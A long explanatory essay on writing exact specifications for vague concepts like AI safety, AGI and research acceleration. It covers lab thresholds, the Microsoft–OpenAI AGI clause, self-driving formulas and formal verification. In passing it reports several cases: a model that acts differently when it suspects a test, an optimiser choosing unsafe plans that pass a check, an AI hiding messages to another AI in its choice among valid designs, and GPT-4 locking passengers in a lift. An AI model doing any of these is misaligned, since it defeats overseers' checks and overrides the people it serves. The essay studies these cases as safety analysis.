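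Under-elicitation mostly makes test results understate what a model can do. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only reflect poor prompting. Models can also behave differently when they notice a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Intervals calculated from test scores don't account for this uncertainty.

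### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

There are two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research. The first is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy explains as "within a factor of 5". The second is for the pace of AI progress to double for reasons that probably involve the automation of research.

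The policy defines the doubling as two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so "effective" compute grows by a factor of nine. At double the pace, it grows by a factor of 81 (nine times nine) in one year. Doubling the nine to get 18 would set the threshold far too low.

| Term | Kind | Why |
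|---|---|---|
| "Double the rate" | Exact number, measurable with error | A long record would settle it, once everyone used the same index |
| "Aggregate capabilities" | Measurable after a choice | Different indexes give different weight to coding, science and so on |
| Fastest earlier pace over "at least three model generations" | Exact number of a vague unit | It isn't clear whether version 5.2 is a new generation after 5.1 |
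| "In the absence of significant AI contributions" | Vague | Researchers came to rely on AI gradually |
| "Observe or expect" | Partly vague | The policy doesn't state how confident the expectation must be |
| "Plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part | Vague | Neither word comes with a probability or a share |

The fourth row can matter as much as the number. Suppose an index of capabilities rose by 10 points a year through 2024, by 14 points in 2025 and by 26 points in 2026. If AI already made a significant contribution in 2025, the fair comparison is with 10 points, and the pace has risen by a factor of 2.6. If it didn't, the fair comparison is with 14 points, and the factor is under 1.9. The verdict therefore depends on when a gradual change became "significant", even if everyone agrees on the measurements.

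Anthropic has fixed other gaps in the definition as readers found them. An earlier version, about compressing two years of progress into one, could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 the company ruled out that reading. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees using the company's best internal model estimate that they are, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-reports are unreliable, but on the productivity reading they would put Anthropic far past the threshold. In July 2026 the company added that the threshold isn't met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown from other causes. In its notes on that change, the company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

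That was an understatement, judging by the following months. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR was already examining the company's internal data by then. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November after an 11-week investigation, estimated that benchmark scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

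The threshold of 2 is near the middle of that interval, so on the data alone the pace was about as likely to have doubled as not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it "plausible" that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that METR calculated that the unpublished version of the risk report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same public documents that the threshold had been crossed. She works at METR but took no part in the project.

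In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the company's direction. The policy allows this, since it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. This provision makes sense because an acceleration appears in benchmarks only after the research behind it has happened, so a threshold based on benchmarks alone would be triggered too late. But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement. The filing doesn't name the future models or give the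 size of the acceleration, and Anthropic had METR withhold most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

So although this threshold contains a number, it fails the condition that independent checkers should agree on the facts. The causes include measurement error, which a longer record would reduce, and secrecy, which is a choice. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

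Whether the threshold has been crossed matters less than it once would have. Under the current policy, crossing it commits Anthropic to plans such as logging all critical AI development work, and to an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. Anthropic has to delay development only under certain conditions, which are also vague, such as having clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

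### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

A company can usually amend a policy it has misjudged. Amending a contract requires the other party's agreement, and both parties may stand to gain or lose money depending on whether a threshold has been met. For several years, for example, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI).

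The concept came from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The aim was to stop an investor from controlling a technology that OpenAI's non-profit parent had promised to develop for everyone's benefit.

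This first version had no sharp boundary. "Highly autonomous" is vague, and "most" is ambiguous even before anyone considers how to measure performance. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 60 earn $30,000 a year and 40 earn $100,000. A system that outperforms only the 40 higher earners does most of the valuable work measured by pay (69 per cent), but not by headcount. The clause did provide a procedure, because a board vote would always produce an answer. However, the board belonged to one of the parties, which stood to gain from a yes vote.

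In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI when it developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Wired later reported that the test applied to what the contract called "sufficient AGI", and that Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had met it.

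A profit figure has a sharp boundary, but the word "able" removes most of that exactness. If OpenAI had to have earned $100 billion, an auditor could settle the matter from the accounts. Whether its systems *could* earn that much depends on a forecast of prices, competitors and costs, and the two companies, each with its own forecasters, could disagree about it. As with the baseball rule and the cameras, making the definition measurable also changed what it defined, and the profit test has little to do with general intelligence. A system that only designed profitable drugs might pass it, while a system that could do any job would fail if rivals gave away something equally good.

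On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a third version. If OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier.

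The panel improved the procedure, since neither party could now decide the question alone, but it didn't make the boundary more precise. The announcement didn't name the experts or state what test they would apply, and a different panel might well have reached a different verdict on the same system. That made the clause harder to predict than the profit test, though probably closer to what people mean by AGI. The companies seem to have recognised the risk, because they added fixed dates that limited how much a verdict could change.

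In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement to rely on the dates instead of on whether AGI had been achieved. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but no longer has exclusive rights. This is by far the most exact of the four versions, because anyone with the payment records can work out when the payments end. But if OpenAI builds a system before 2032 that everyone agrees is AGI, the licence will cover it, which the original clause was meant to prevent.

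## Exact conditions that are stricter than the concept requires

Microsoft and OpenAI made their contract exact by dropping the concept of AGI from it. A safety specification can't drop the concept of safety, but it may not have to match the concept exactly. An engineer who posts a 10-tonne limit on a bridge usually can't say at what weight the bridge becomes unsafe. She only needs to be sure that it is safe up to 10 tonnes.

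Premise 4 of the argument against exact specifications is that an adequate specification must match its concepts case by case. The main reply is that an exact condition only has to be sufficient for safety, meaning that all behaviour that meets it is safe, even though some safe behaviour fails it.

### Permitted cases inside clearly safe cases

Let $B$ be everything the system can do, $E$ everything the exact specification permits, and $D$ everything that is definitely safe, however anyone reasonably draws the boundary. The specification does its job if

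$$B \subseteq E \subseteq D$$

where $\subseteq$ means "lies entirely inside". A verifier can try to prove that $B$ lies inside $E$, because both have exact definitions. It can't prove that $E$ lies inside $D$, because "safe" is vague, so people have to argue for that part. They can do so without finding the boundary of "safe". Doctors who disagree about whether it is harmful to tell a smoker with a new cough to wait 60 days can still agree that 10 days is fine.

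Suppose, as before, that waits of up to 20 days are clearly harmless and waits of 120 days or more are clearly harmful, and that the specification permits waits of at most 10 days.

| Advised wait | Status | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 days | Clearly harmless | Yes |
| 11 to 20 days | Clearly harmless | No |
| 21 to 119 days | Borderline | No |
| 120 days or more | Clearly harmful | No |

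"Clearly harmless" is also vague, so the figure of 20 is doubtful. This doubt matters much less than it did for the drafter who wanted to match the concept, because 10 is well below any plausible boundary.

$E$ is hard to write because every case it permits must lie inside $D$, including cases the drafter never thought of. A wait of 10 days is harmless for a smoker who otherwise feels well, but not for one who is coughing up blood. A specification that covers only the number of days permits the same advice to both. The drafter has to keep adding conditions until $E$ permits no dangerous case, and a verifier can't check whether she has finished, because it has no definition of $D$.

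She also has to leave something in $E$. A chatbot that refuses every question never gives harmful advice, but nobody would want it.

### A safe distance to the car in front

The best-developed example of a sufficient condition comes from driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted a better test of safety than miles driven. They calculated that it would take about 30 billion miles to show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours, and that engineers would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

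"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" aims to make the legal duty to take reasonable care precise, so that a car that obeys the rules never causes an accident. It doesn't try to prove that a car will never be in one. A car in the middle of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it steer into it, and the only way to rule this out is to leave it parked. The simplest of the paper's rules is not to hit the car in front.

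Suppose two cars are in a single lane, with the rear car moving at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case that the rule allows for:

- The front car suddenly brakes at a rate $b_f$, the hardest braking that the rule assumes. It travels $v_f^2/(2b_f)$ before it stops.
- The rear car takes $\rho$ seconds to respond and meanwhile accelerates at a rate $a$. It travels $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$.
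- The rear car then brakes at a gentler rate $b_r$ and travels another $(v_r+a\rho)^2/(2b_r)$ before it stops.

The gap has to cover the difference between the distances that the two cars travel:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

With at least this gap, the cars won't be touching once both have stopped. They can't collide earlier either, because the front car brakes harder. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

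Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives sample values: a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. If both cars are doing 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the minimum gap is

$$20 \times 0.3 + \tfrac12 \times 2 \times 0.3^2 + \frac{20.6^2}{2 \times 4} - \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 34.1 \text{ metres}$$

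If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must brake at the rate $b_r$ or harder, starting within the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Hasuo points out that the condition refers only to current positions and speeds. The car can therefore check it immediately, although the guarantee is about the future. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proves that it prevents collisions within the model.

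The rule is stricter than safety requires. Drivers often follow at 25 metres at this speed and arrive unharmed, usually because the car in front doesn't brake suddenly.

### Choosing the parameters

Changing one assumption at a time changes the minimum gap a great deal. The last column shows how many cars per hour one lane could carry if every car were five metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

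| Assumption | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hasuo's sample values | 34.1 m | 1,840 |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 39.1 m | 1,630 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 59.1 m | 1,120 |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 16.5 m | 3,360 |

The proof is valid for every row, but only while the assumptions hold. Suppose the rule assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but a car with very good tyres brakes at 10. That car stops five metres shorter than the rule allows for, and a rear car that responds no better than the rule requires will hit it at about 23 km/h. Choosing 8 instead of 10 therefore makes room for about 200 more cars an hour but allows some crashes of this kind.

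Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the RSS parameters as a trade-off between soundness, meaning that the assumptions rarely fail, and usefulness. If a car had to allow for the car ahead stopping instantly, it would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would disrupt normal traffic. The researchers want regulators to set the parameter values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

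Ordinary traffic data is of limited help in setting the parameter for the hardest braking. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) extracted 38 scenarios from motorway recordings in which the car in front braked, and the hardest braking was 3.3 m/s². The parameter is meant for much rarer events, and 38 ordinary ones can't show how often somebody brakes at 8 or 10 m/s².

The right values also depend on the weather. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a neural network to interpret camera images, adapts the formula to the road surface, and adds distance when visibility is poor. This seems more sensible than using one value for all conditions, but the guarantee then also depends on the network's estimate of how slippery the road is.

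### The cut-in formula in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have put similar formulas into law. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed for extended periods. The original version covered only motorway driving below 60 km/h, without lane changes, as *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) notes.

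One paragraph covers a slower car that cuts in ahead. The system has to avoid a collision if the time to collision, meaning the time until the cars would meet if neither changed speed or direction, is above a threshold. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) models this rule as braking at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.35 seconds, which gives

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

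where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. The system gets closer by $0.35\,v_{\text{rel}}$ metres before it brakes and by $v_{\text{rel}}^2/(2 \times 6)$ metres while it slows to the other car's speed. Dividing the total by $v_{\text{rel}}$ gives the threshold.

Suppose the system is driving at 60 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h. The difference is 5.56 metres per second, so the threshold is about 0.81 seconds, or 4.5 metres. The system must avoid hitting a car that cuts in five metres ahead, but hitting one that cuts in four metres ahead doesn't break this rule. Eight of the 136 cut-ins in *The ConScenD Dataset* began with less than five metres between the cars.

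Both this formula and the RSS distance are exact. A car that obeys the RSS rule won't hit the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold, but a car that obeys the cut-in rule may still hit someone who cuts in at four metres. The cut-in rule is useful mainly for identifying failures, because a system that breaks it has had a collision that it had enough time to avoid.

*Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticises a similar formula in draft EU rules for applying only once the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane. The paper calls this limit arbitrary and argues that it leaves out common dangerous situations. For example, if a car moves across from very close by, braking may not help, and the system has to steer away.

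### What happened when researchers formalised German traffic law

Regulation 157 also requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by engineers and lawyers in Germany to put those rules into logic. They found more than 160 rules relevant to motorway driving and formalised 111 of them. Most of the others only define terms.

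The rules needed more than 600 terms. About half were things a car's sensors might recognise, such as a vehicle, and the researchers tried to define the rest. That left just under 60 terms without a complete definition, about half of which they identified as vague legal concepts. These terms affected so many rules that only 62 per cent of the formalised rules were complete.

The researchers dealt with the gaps by writing each rule twice, once to detect when a driver has clearly obeyed it and once to detect when a driver has clearly broken it. One rule requires drivers, "generally", to leave enough distance to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. "Generally" allows for exceptions, such as driving in a convoy or moving off after waiting in traffic. In their example, the version for obedience makes an exception only for convoys. The version for violations applies only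 to vehicles outside a convoy that are moving faster than 10 metres per second.

| Situation | Clearly obeyed? | Clearly broken? |
|---|---|---|
| Enough distance | Yes | No |
| Too close, 20 m/s, no convoy | No | Yes |
| Too close, 5 m/s, no convoy | No | No |

In the last case, the driver may be moving off after a queue, which the law allows, or driving too close, and the program does not determine which.

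Westhofen and colleagues conclude that a program's classifications under traffic rules will never perfectly match a legal expert's. They aim for a program that classifies a manoeuvre as lawful only when a legal expert would. This is the requirement that $E$ lie inside $D$, with "lawful" in place of "safe". Testing it takes a lot of work, and they had built simulated scenarios for only 26 of the rules.

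### Competent drivers

The UN has since adopted much broader rules, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates to 24 June 2026. Their central requirement is a standard instead of a formula. A system has to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer has to show that it poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the January draft described the driver as "competent and careful".

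Regulation 157 uses almost the same phrase but attaches numbers to it. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* describes the mathematical model of a "careful and competent" driver in an appendix to the regulation. The modelled driver first lifts a foot off the accelerator, which slows the car at 0.4 m/s², then brakes increasingly hard, reaching a deceleration of 7.59 m/s² after about 0.6 seconds. The model is an explication of "competent" in Carnap's sense, an exact replacement for a vague word, but it covers only a few motorway situations.

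A driverless taxi in a city may have to respond to a police officer waving it through a red light or a child chasing a ball between parked cars. Nobody has a formula for every such situation. The change therefore fits Kaplow's view that standards work better than rules for conduct that varies.

Manufacturers have to support their claims with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The safety case could include a proof about following distances, but someone would still have to judge whether the whole argument shows that the car drives as well as a competent person.

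### Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds against wider use

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that guarantees of this kind will work for systems far more capable than cars. Andrew Dickson has argued that they won't, at least for the threats that matter most. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, quotes many of his objections in her reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about models, and models of the physical world are rough. Engineers formally verified software on the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program would run as designed, not that the spacecraft would land or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson also thinks that a proof about the world would need far more data about its starting state than anyone could collect. Even with a valid proof,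 he adds, a buyer couldn't easily tell whether a machine was the one described in the proof.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a related case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argued that large neural networks are far beyond what verifiers can handle, and that after proving something relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model is accurate. He would rather people spent that effort working out directly what could go wrong. His example was a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. He said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He still wants formal verification to be one of several approaches to safety, and objects mainly to overclaiming.

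### Accuracy without exactness

Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. For a sound guarantee, she writes, "what we need first and foremost is accuracy, not exactness". For example, if a model predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 31, the prediction was accurate but not exact.

She calls such a model a sound over-approximation, because it allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps for some things that can't. Let $R$ be the set of outcomes that could really follow an action, $M$ the outcomes that the model allows, and $A$ the acceptable ones. If

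$$R \subseteq M \subseteq A$$

then every real outcome is acceptable, even if $M$ is much larger than $R$. RSS works this way. It doesn't predict how the car in front will brake, but allows for any braking up to 8 m/s².

This is a good answer to Dickson's demand for complete data, since a model can leave many quantities open. It doesn't fully answer Hatfield-Dodds, because somebody still has to show that $R$ lies inside $M$. A prediction of "below 50" is wrong if the temperature reaches 51, and the proof then guarantees nothing. Ammann responds, as the original proposal does, that a written model at least lets people read the assumptions.

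She also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup if observations stop matching the model. In one design, the verifier only has to check, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still return the system to safety. This is much easier than proving that the main system will always behave well. The approach suits a power station that operators can switch to a cautious mode, but it is less helpful for a single action that can't be undone, such as releasing a virus.

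Ammann answers the DNA example with a deliberately crude test. Predicting how ill a virus would make someone might require a simulation of the whole body. But she argues that we can guarantee a virus can't infect a person by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and confirming that no pair would let it in. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which use viruses to carry genes into cells.

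This problem is much more manageable than the one Hatfield-Dodds described, but "can't enter a human cell" isn't sufficient for "harmless". A virus that destroyed the world's wheat could pass the test, and so could the gene for a poison. The model of cell entry also has to be complete. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the surface of cells, so a test that considered only proteins could miss them. A regulator could add conditions for crops, toxins and sugars, but like the drafter of the cough rule, she would then have to ask whether the list was complete.

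Ammann, one of the approach's main defenders, thinks it suits electrical grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

### The harms nobody can list

The problem of unfinished lists also affects software. Proving that a program does what its designer wants is difficult but possible, whereas proving that it won't harm any other program is a different task because the proof depends on those other programs. A programmer who joined the debate over Dickson's objections gave the example of an old database server somewhere on the internet with an undiscovered bug that a series of ordinary requests might trigger. To prove that a new program never sends such a series, the verifier would need the code of that server and of every other system the program might contact.

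The designer could forbid the program from contacting any other system, which would be sufficient for safety but would make most programs useless. She could instead permit only a short list of well-understood requests. But an ordinary request can trigger a bug in the system that receives it, so this condition isn't sufficient unless she knows the receiving systems.

Omohundro has described a narrower aim that avoids much of this problem. He wants to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI systems, not to prove that the AI systems will behave well. The specification describes the target of the attack, for example "this server never reveals its secret key to an attacker of a given class". The verifier needs the code and a model of one server, instead of a description of everything an attacker might harm. An untrusted AI system could design the server, as long as it supplied a proof that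 a small trusted program could check.

"The key never leaves the server" is also far more exact than "no harm". Its main weakness is coverage, because a proof about the server doesn't stop an attacker from targeting an older, unverified system or deceiving an employee.

### Forbidden good behaviour and Goodhart's law

A stricter condition rules out more useful behaviour, as the traffic figures and the gene therapies illustrate. Competition makes this loss a safety problem too. If a verified delivery robot refuses half its jobs, customers may switch to an unverified one, and the proof will then protect very few people.

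A drafter who wants to forbid less may be tempted to use a condition that usually goes with safety but doesn't guarantee it. The danger is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, a principle known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Suppose an AI system is choosing among 1,000 plans for running a factory. A test passes 200 of them, of which 198 are safe and two are not. If someone picks a passing plan at random, there is a 1 per cent chance that it is unsafe. But suppose the two unsafe plans are the most profitable because they skip maintenance. A system that picks the most profitable passing plan will then choose an unsafe one every time, even though the test is still right about 99 per cent of the plans it passes.

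If a condition is sufficient for safety, every plan that passes is safe, however hard the system searches among them. This is the strongest reason to accept the drawbacks of an overly strict condition when the system is a powerful optimiser.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe similar problems with common measures of self-driving safety. A company can collect miles on empty roads, or avoid heavy traffic so that its test drivers rarely need to take over. If regulators test cars on a fixed set of scenarios, engineers may build a car that does well on those scenarios and badly on others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model does well on its training examples but not on new ones.

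A sufficient condition guarantees safety only while its assumptions hold. Suppose a car calculates its following distance from an estimate of the road's grip, and its planner is rewarded for short journeys. The planner may learn to choose roads where the estimate is too high, because the formula then permits smaller gaps. The formula is sufficient for safety only when it uses the true grip, so with an estimate it is a proxy.

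A system could also misuse the freedom that a specification leaves it. If 1,024 designs all satisfy the specification, an AI system's choice among them can carry 10 bits of hidden information, perhaps as a message to another AI system. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The system could then choose only between giving the answer and withholding it, which is one bit. Since many practical problems have more than one good solution, she also suggests a weaker requirement that limits how much information the choice can carry.

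### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed-safety proposal, designed it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

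In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the upcoming selection of a team to develop specialised AI for its programme, and put more effort into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities.

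His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall suits this approach because its job can be stated as a condition on data, such as letting through only messages from approved senders, so the exact predicate nearly matches the concept. A proof wouldn't show that the power grid was safe, though, since someone could break into an approved sender's computer.

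Dalrymple also expects AI developers to want such tools for training. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem, which is another example of Goodhart's law. A proof is much harder to fake because it has to cover every case, though it can still be a proof of the wrong specification.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that ARIA moved £18 million into the tools. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. This is close to Omohundro's aim of protecting the targets. She cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software, including software on a helicopter that carried people, withstood sustained attacks by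 expert testers. Verification used to take too much human labour to be widely used, and she expects AI to reduce that labour.

The thesis still includes specifications of harm. One example is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This baseline is as disputable here as in the formal definitions of harm, because doing nothing can be a poor alternative for a system that runs a power grid.

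As AI systems write more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and their assumptions, so people will have to check these carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also supports research on how the people affected by a specification could decide together how much risk to accept.

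## Predicates that are learned, probabilistic or written in ordinary language

The argument against exact safety specifications began with the premise that a proof of safety needs exact predicates. A drafter who can't write those predicates could instead state her rules in ordinary language and let a model interpret them, train a network to recognise the concept she can't define, or settle for bounding the probability of harm. Each option makes a specification easier to write but changes what anyone can prove with it.

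### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety on eight levels, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table adds an example of each level.

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A model released with no stated limits |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | Testers rating a chatbot's answers |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI model | A company's written principles for its chatbot |
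| 3 | Hand-written formal conditions for limited properties | A minimum distance to the car in front |
| 4 | Logical formulas with trained networks inside them | "If the network detects a stop sign, the car slows down" |
| 5 | Formal conditions that AI systems write and people audit | Formulas translated from an engineer's requirements |
| 6 | Hand-written formal conditions for comprehensive properties | A full definition of harm |
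| 7 | A complete formal account of everything people might want | None exists |

The levels are not ranked by exactness. The conditions at level 3 are exact but rank below level 4, presumably because a following distance covers little of what can go wrong.

Levels 2 and 4 both rely on a trained model, and the difference between them is how much the model has to interpret. Suppose a chatbot must never tell anyone with a serious symptom to wait more than ten days before seeing a doctor. At level 2, the company gives this sentence and a conversation to a language model, which returns a verdict. At level 4, a drafter writes

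$$\forall x\,[\,\mathrm{Serious}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{wait}(x) \le 10\,]$$

where $x$ is a conversation, $\mathrm{wait}(x)$ is the number of days that the chatbot enters in a form, and a network trained on doctors' judgements decides $\mathrm{Serious}(x)$. "Every", "if" and "more than ten" now have fixed meanings, so a solver can reason with them. At level 2, the model interprets those words along with "serious", and it might let an eleven-day wait pass because the patient sounded calm. The formula also isolates the doubtful part. An auditor can compare the network for $\mathrm{Serious}(x)$ with doctors' opinions, whereas a verdict on the whole sentence doesn't show which word caused it.

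### How consistently models apply written rules

AI companies already work at level 2. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long document about how its models should behave, and Anthropic has trained its Claude models on a list of principles that it calls a constitution. In the original version of Anthropic's method, a model revises its answers using a random principle, and a model judges which of two answers follows a principle better. Developers then train on the results. If the judge sometimes takes "harm" to mean physical injury and sometimes includes hurt feelings, the training data will be inconsistent.

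*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on interpretation. In the paper, GPT-4 operated a lift under Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid injuring people or letting them come to harm through inaction. Earlier passengers had mentioned a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. When it was later told that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that holding them any longer risked more harm than good.

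To measure the problem, the researchers adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and asked five open-weight models whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85 per cent. One of the two requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

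Unanimity among five judges is a demanding test. If each judge independently gave the usual answer 87 per cent of the time, the five would still disagree in about half of the cases. A disagreement rate of 85 per cent is harder to attribute to the strictness of the test, because it corresponds to judges who give the usual answer only about 68 per cent of the time. But some of the disagreement probably arises because the constitution asks which of two responses better fits a principle, and the researchers turned this into a requirement on a single response. It is hard to say whether a pancake recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit, though it may be easier to say which of two replies comes closer to doing so.

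In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's Model Spec as written. They had language models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. One request was for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely save 50 per cent of its IT costs. Three models then judged whether each of 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with the Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent.

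| Judges | Agreed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 51% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 51% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 54% |

The last column shows how often two judges would have agreed if each had flagged responses at random at their own rate. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges, was 0.42. The requests were meant to be difficult, so the judges would probably agree more often about everyday ones, but a safety specification matters most in difficult cases.

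After checking examples, Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the Spec, not from carelessness. In one example, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response listed other topics accurately. o3 rated the response acceptable because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet marked the omissions as a failure of factual accuracy. A more capable judge might not settle this, because the Spec doesn't make clear whether leaving something out can be inaccurate.

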